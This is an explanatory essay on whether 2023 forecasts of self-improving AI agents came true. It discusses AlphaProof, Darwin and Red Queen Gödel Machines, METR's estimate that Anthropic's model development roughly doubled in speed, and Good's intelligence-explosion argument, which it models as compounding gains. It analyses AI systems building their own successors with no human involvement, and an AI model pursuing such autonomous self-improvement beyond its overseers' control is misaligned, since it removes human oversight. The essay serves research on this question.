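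In ByteDance Seed's comparison, agents that kept their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh. This is more convincing evidence of learning than a rising curve of best-so-far scores, which can never fall and which even random attempts would push up. The agents improved through their own activity, but the weights of their models stayed the same, and nothing in the basic setup carries lessons from one task to another. The tasks were also mostly new, with no long-standing records to break.

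### Were the winners of 2026 self-improving?

By late 2026 decisive wins were no longer rare. *ExpEvolve* (2026) cites two from OpenAI. In May a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published results on ten open problems, with computer-checked proofs. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped resolve a 59-year-old nuclear fusion conjecture in a few hours.

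An equally clear win came in an interactive environment, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize, the test's maker, verified the result, and Mowshowitz's newsletter quoted it. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Either score would count as crushing the previous state of the art.

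Whether these models are self-improving agents depends on whether their training counts as self-improvement. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning for its reasoning models since 2024, so they learn partly from their own attempts, as AlphaProof did. If that counts, the forecast has come true several times.

On that reading, almost every leading model would qualify. GPT-4 had already met Benaich's own sense of "crush" by 2023, so there would have been little point in forecasting that some later model would do the same. The word "self-improving" was presumably meant to exclude some systems. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of GPT-6.2 Astra's practice from the effects of more computing power, better data and the work of OpenAI's staff, whereas Hubert and colleagues measured how much AlphaProof gained from its own practice.

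AlphaProof therefore remains the best match for the forecast, even though it dates from the original forecast period. The Darwin Gödel Machine more clearly improved itself but performed far below the best systems. Astra won by a larger margin, but there is less evidence that it improved itself.

### How the forecasters judged their later versions

The State of AI Report has not changed its verdict on the 2023 forecast. It also made two related forecasts. Its essay *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, written before the 2026 grades, treats all three as versions of the same prediction.

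The 2024 version of the forecast was that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist", and it came true. According to Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 ran its own experiments and wrote three papers, one of which passed review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading conference. State of AI Report's *Predictions* notes that the researchers then withdrew the paper, as they had agreed in advance. A workshop is easier to get into than the main conference, but the forecast explicitly allowed for workshops.

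For 2025, the State of AI Report set a harder test, a "meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end", from hypothesis to paper. In 2026 it graded this forecast as partly met. It named discoveries reported by Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Gemini Co-Scientist, but found no broad agreement that they were significant. An earlier evaluation of Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyzes data for about 12 hours at a time, shows why significance is hard to settle. Reviewers judged 79.4% of its claims to be supported by the evidence, but only around 60% of those that linked different fields, where new ideas were most likely.

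The essay places AlphaEvolve just short of the standard because people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided that the result mattered. That standard is reasonable for end-to-end discovery, but the 2023 forecast never required an agent to choose its own problem, so AlphaEvolve shouldn't be rejected under that forecast for this reason. The later forecasts also dropped the requirement that the agent improve itself, so AI Scientist-v2 could make one of them correct without getting any better at research.

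One of the forecasts for 2027 moves back toward the original idea. The forecast is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This would still test whether AI can do the research better than people, and a team could pass without using any of its discoveries to improve itself.

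## What does the result say about recursive self-improvement?

The 2023 forecast required an agent to get better at a task through its own activity. Recursive self-improvement also requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Voyager met the first requirement and, to a small extent, the second, because GPT-4 built harder Minecraft programs out of the ones it had saved. But nothing Voyager learned could improve GPT-4 itself. Benaich and Chalmers graded the forecast NO, but neither that grade nor a YES would settle whether improvements compound.

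### Good's argument and a simple model

The idea that improvements compound goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

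Good's premises support the claim that such a machine could design a better one, but they don't show how much better. If each new machine is a smaller advance than the one before, progress slows and may never amount to an explosion, even with no people involved.

Suppose the first round of self-improvement yields a gain *g*, and every later round yields *r* times the gain before it. After *n* rounds the total gain is

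*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … + *gr*^(*n*−1) = *g*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*),

as long as *r* isn't exactly 1. When *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1, every round adds the same amount, and when it is higher, every round adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit. Two opposing effects determine *r*. Each round makes the AI a better researcher, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries.

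In a hypothetical example, agent A gains 30 points in its first round and has an *r* of 0.5, while agent B gains 10 points but has an *r* of 1.2.

| Rounds completed | Agent A's total gain | Agent B's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 | 22 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 74.4 |

If the old record were 40 points above the starting level, A would have beaten it easily after three rounds and B would have fallen short, even though A can never gain more than 60 points in total and B has no limit on its gains.

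One score isn't enough to estimate *r*, because the score also depends on the size of the first gain. Researchers need the gains from several rounds, with people and computing power contributing the same amount each time. They also need a scale with no maximum, since on a test scored out of 100 even B would eventually seem to level off. Most published results provide much less. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench is a total across rounds, and AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a single gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

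### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Some of that evidence came out in September 2026, when Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model, Claude, carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own next version.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from under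 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, even allowing for Claude having graded its own role. But the index measures who does the work, and handing work to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress. For example, a researcher who delegates a quarter of her tasks gains little if she still waits just as long for her experiments to finish.

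Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and tried to measure how fast the company was improving its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

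The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than the others.

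METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. They were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears most directly on *r*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is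 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

A doubling of speed would fit an *r* above 1, but it would also fit a one-time boost from a tool that makes research twice as fast and then stops improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the pace had nearly doubled once before, starting around April 2024. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts at almost the same time, so the new doubling comes on top of the earlier one. Two accelerations in a row suggest self-improvement more strongly than one does, but if a new training method caused the first, it is not evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

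Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had argued in July that the boost was a one-time event. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he noted that Claude Mythos Preview had delivered about six months of progress in three, but that progress returned to the old rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Mythos was also much larger than earlier models, which might explain the jump. The later data weaken this argument. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but the faster pace appears to have continued once the internal models METR saw are included.

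Anthropic described the acceleration more cautiously than METR did. Its public report in August acknowledged that research had sped up significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

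Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the policy alongside her colleagues' assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her conclusion depends on that assessment, so it isn't separate evidence that AI is speeding up the research.

### Will AI take over the research?

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He based this on public evidence. In 2022, he wrote, the best models could do software tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours, succeeding half the time. On an Anthropic test of making a small language model train faster, Claude's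 average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but argues it may not need to. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, are rare. Most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at much of that work, so even an uncreative AI could push the field forward, though more slowly than one with original ideas. This is a strong argument that AI research can be automated, but weaker support for an intelligence explosion. A system could build its successor alone and still produce only a small improvement, followed by an even smaller one.

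Wiblin gives several reasons to expect that. If AI replaced Anthropic's whole research staff, the company would still need computer chips to run experiments and train models, and the shortage of chips would matter more as labor became abundant. Problems also get harder. An AI researcher told him that a year's work from his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, but that better tools had only kept progress roughly steady. Similarly, Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without radically speeding up progress.

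Estimates of the effect of faster research labor differ widely. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that research labor would have to become about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take far more, roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing.

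Research judgment may be harder to automate than coding. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could suggest better research directions than its staff had chosen, and Mythos did so 64% of the time. But as Wiblin points out, that figure covers cases where the researchers already believed they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time. AI models judged which direction was better.

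AI does better on research tasks that end in a clear score. FrontierML gives an agent 21 machine learning tasks and a budget for data and computing power on each. Clark reports in *AI sub-contractors; a wet lab for AI; and subterfuge during development* that with $200 per task, the best agent, Opus 5.5, raised the average score by 58.8 points, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. With $10 per task, the gains were 45.4 and 56 points. The agent came fairly close to the human researcher, and the gap narrowed when both had more to spend.

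Everyday work at a research group was harder. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which the group gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index.

The contrast fits what Wiblin considers the strongest case against rapid progress. AI excels at clearly defined tasks with quick feedback, but most jobs are messier, and it can take months to learn whether a decision was right. He thinks some parts of AI research could be messy enough to lag many years behind coding. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or plateau. More data may not end the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research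 works and can read the same figures in opposite ways.

### The test as a ceiling

Progress also depends on having tests hard enough to measure it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An agent that edits its own code can stop improving altogether if its test is inadequate.

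In mid-2026, a group led from the University of Cambridge (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues) explained why. An agent that improves its own code keeps only the changes that raise its score. Once the strongest versions all score about the same, the test no longer shows which one to build on, and the search stalls. In the simple model, the measured gains shrink toward zero and *r* appears to be below 1, even if a better test would have revealed further improvements.

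The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator along with the agent. It builds on methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but judges each agent by how well its line of descendants performs, because some useful edits don't improve performance immediately.

If the evaluator changed constantly, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better agent, so the system keeps it fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with new ones on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and replaces it only if a new one is better by a statistically convincing margin. After a replacement, the system deletes all the old evaluator's scores. When the researchers kept those scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Each replacement requires retesting some agents, so the system spaces the checkpoints further apart as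 the search goes on, which keeps the amount of retesting manageable.

On coding tasks, adding an AI reviewer to the ordinary tests gave a higher success rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). About 90% of accepted edits changed code that the coding agent and the reviewer shared, so one edit could improve both.

The gains were largest in writing scientific papers, which has no simple test of success. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by a writer developed under a fixed evaluator. After a similar amount of searching, a writer from the new system got 38.8% accepted. The best writer the search found reached 40.5%, after about five times as much searching. Changing the evaluator clearly raised the acceptance rate, but the extra 1.7 points from more searching look more like diminishing returns than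 runaway growth. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, and the scores don't show how human reviewers would have judged the papers.

Mathematical proofs were harder. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system, but the hand-designed system wrote perfect proofs more often (55.0% against 48.3%). The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can scale.

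The fixed examples keep the evaluator's standards from becoming meaningless, but they also limit it to qualities that the examples can already measure. Iacob and colleagues hope to overcome this limit by adding further goals and keeping the examples only as a safeguard. In one experiment, they rewarded a reviewer for catching AI-written papers that its predecessor had wrongly favored. The reviewer became harsher on those papers while staying about as accurate on the fixed examples. But people chose that goal, so the system hasn't yet learned to decide for itself what counts as an improvement.

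### Two open forecasts

Benaich (2026) wrote in *State of AI Report 2026* that AI was already helping to build better AI, but that sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement "remains to be demonstrated". He cited Anthropic's index and a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a model's training code, runs five-minute experiments on a single chip and keeps the changes that work. Benaich most wants to see agents develop scientific taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and know when to give up on a familiar approach.

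He forecasts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research, in a contest that would test for this. Both sides get the same budget, so the team can't win just by running more experiments, and a victory would be good evidence that AI can match human research judgment. It wouldn't reveal *r* unless the team then used its discoveries to improve itself, entered the contest again on the same budget and made a larger gain than before.

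The other forecast is about an agent that halves its failure rate after a month of customer work. Benaich calls this a practical measure of continual learning. The tasks must be new, so an agent couldn't pass by memorizing old answers.

Even a second month of equal success would be hard to interpret, because *r* depends on how progress is measured. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 40% to 20% in the first month and to 10% in the second. The gain in percentage points has halved, so *r* is 0.5 and the total gain can never exceed 40 points. But the agent halved its failure rate in both months, so *r* is 1 if progress is measured in halvings.
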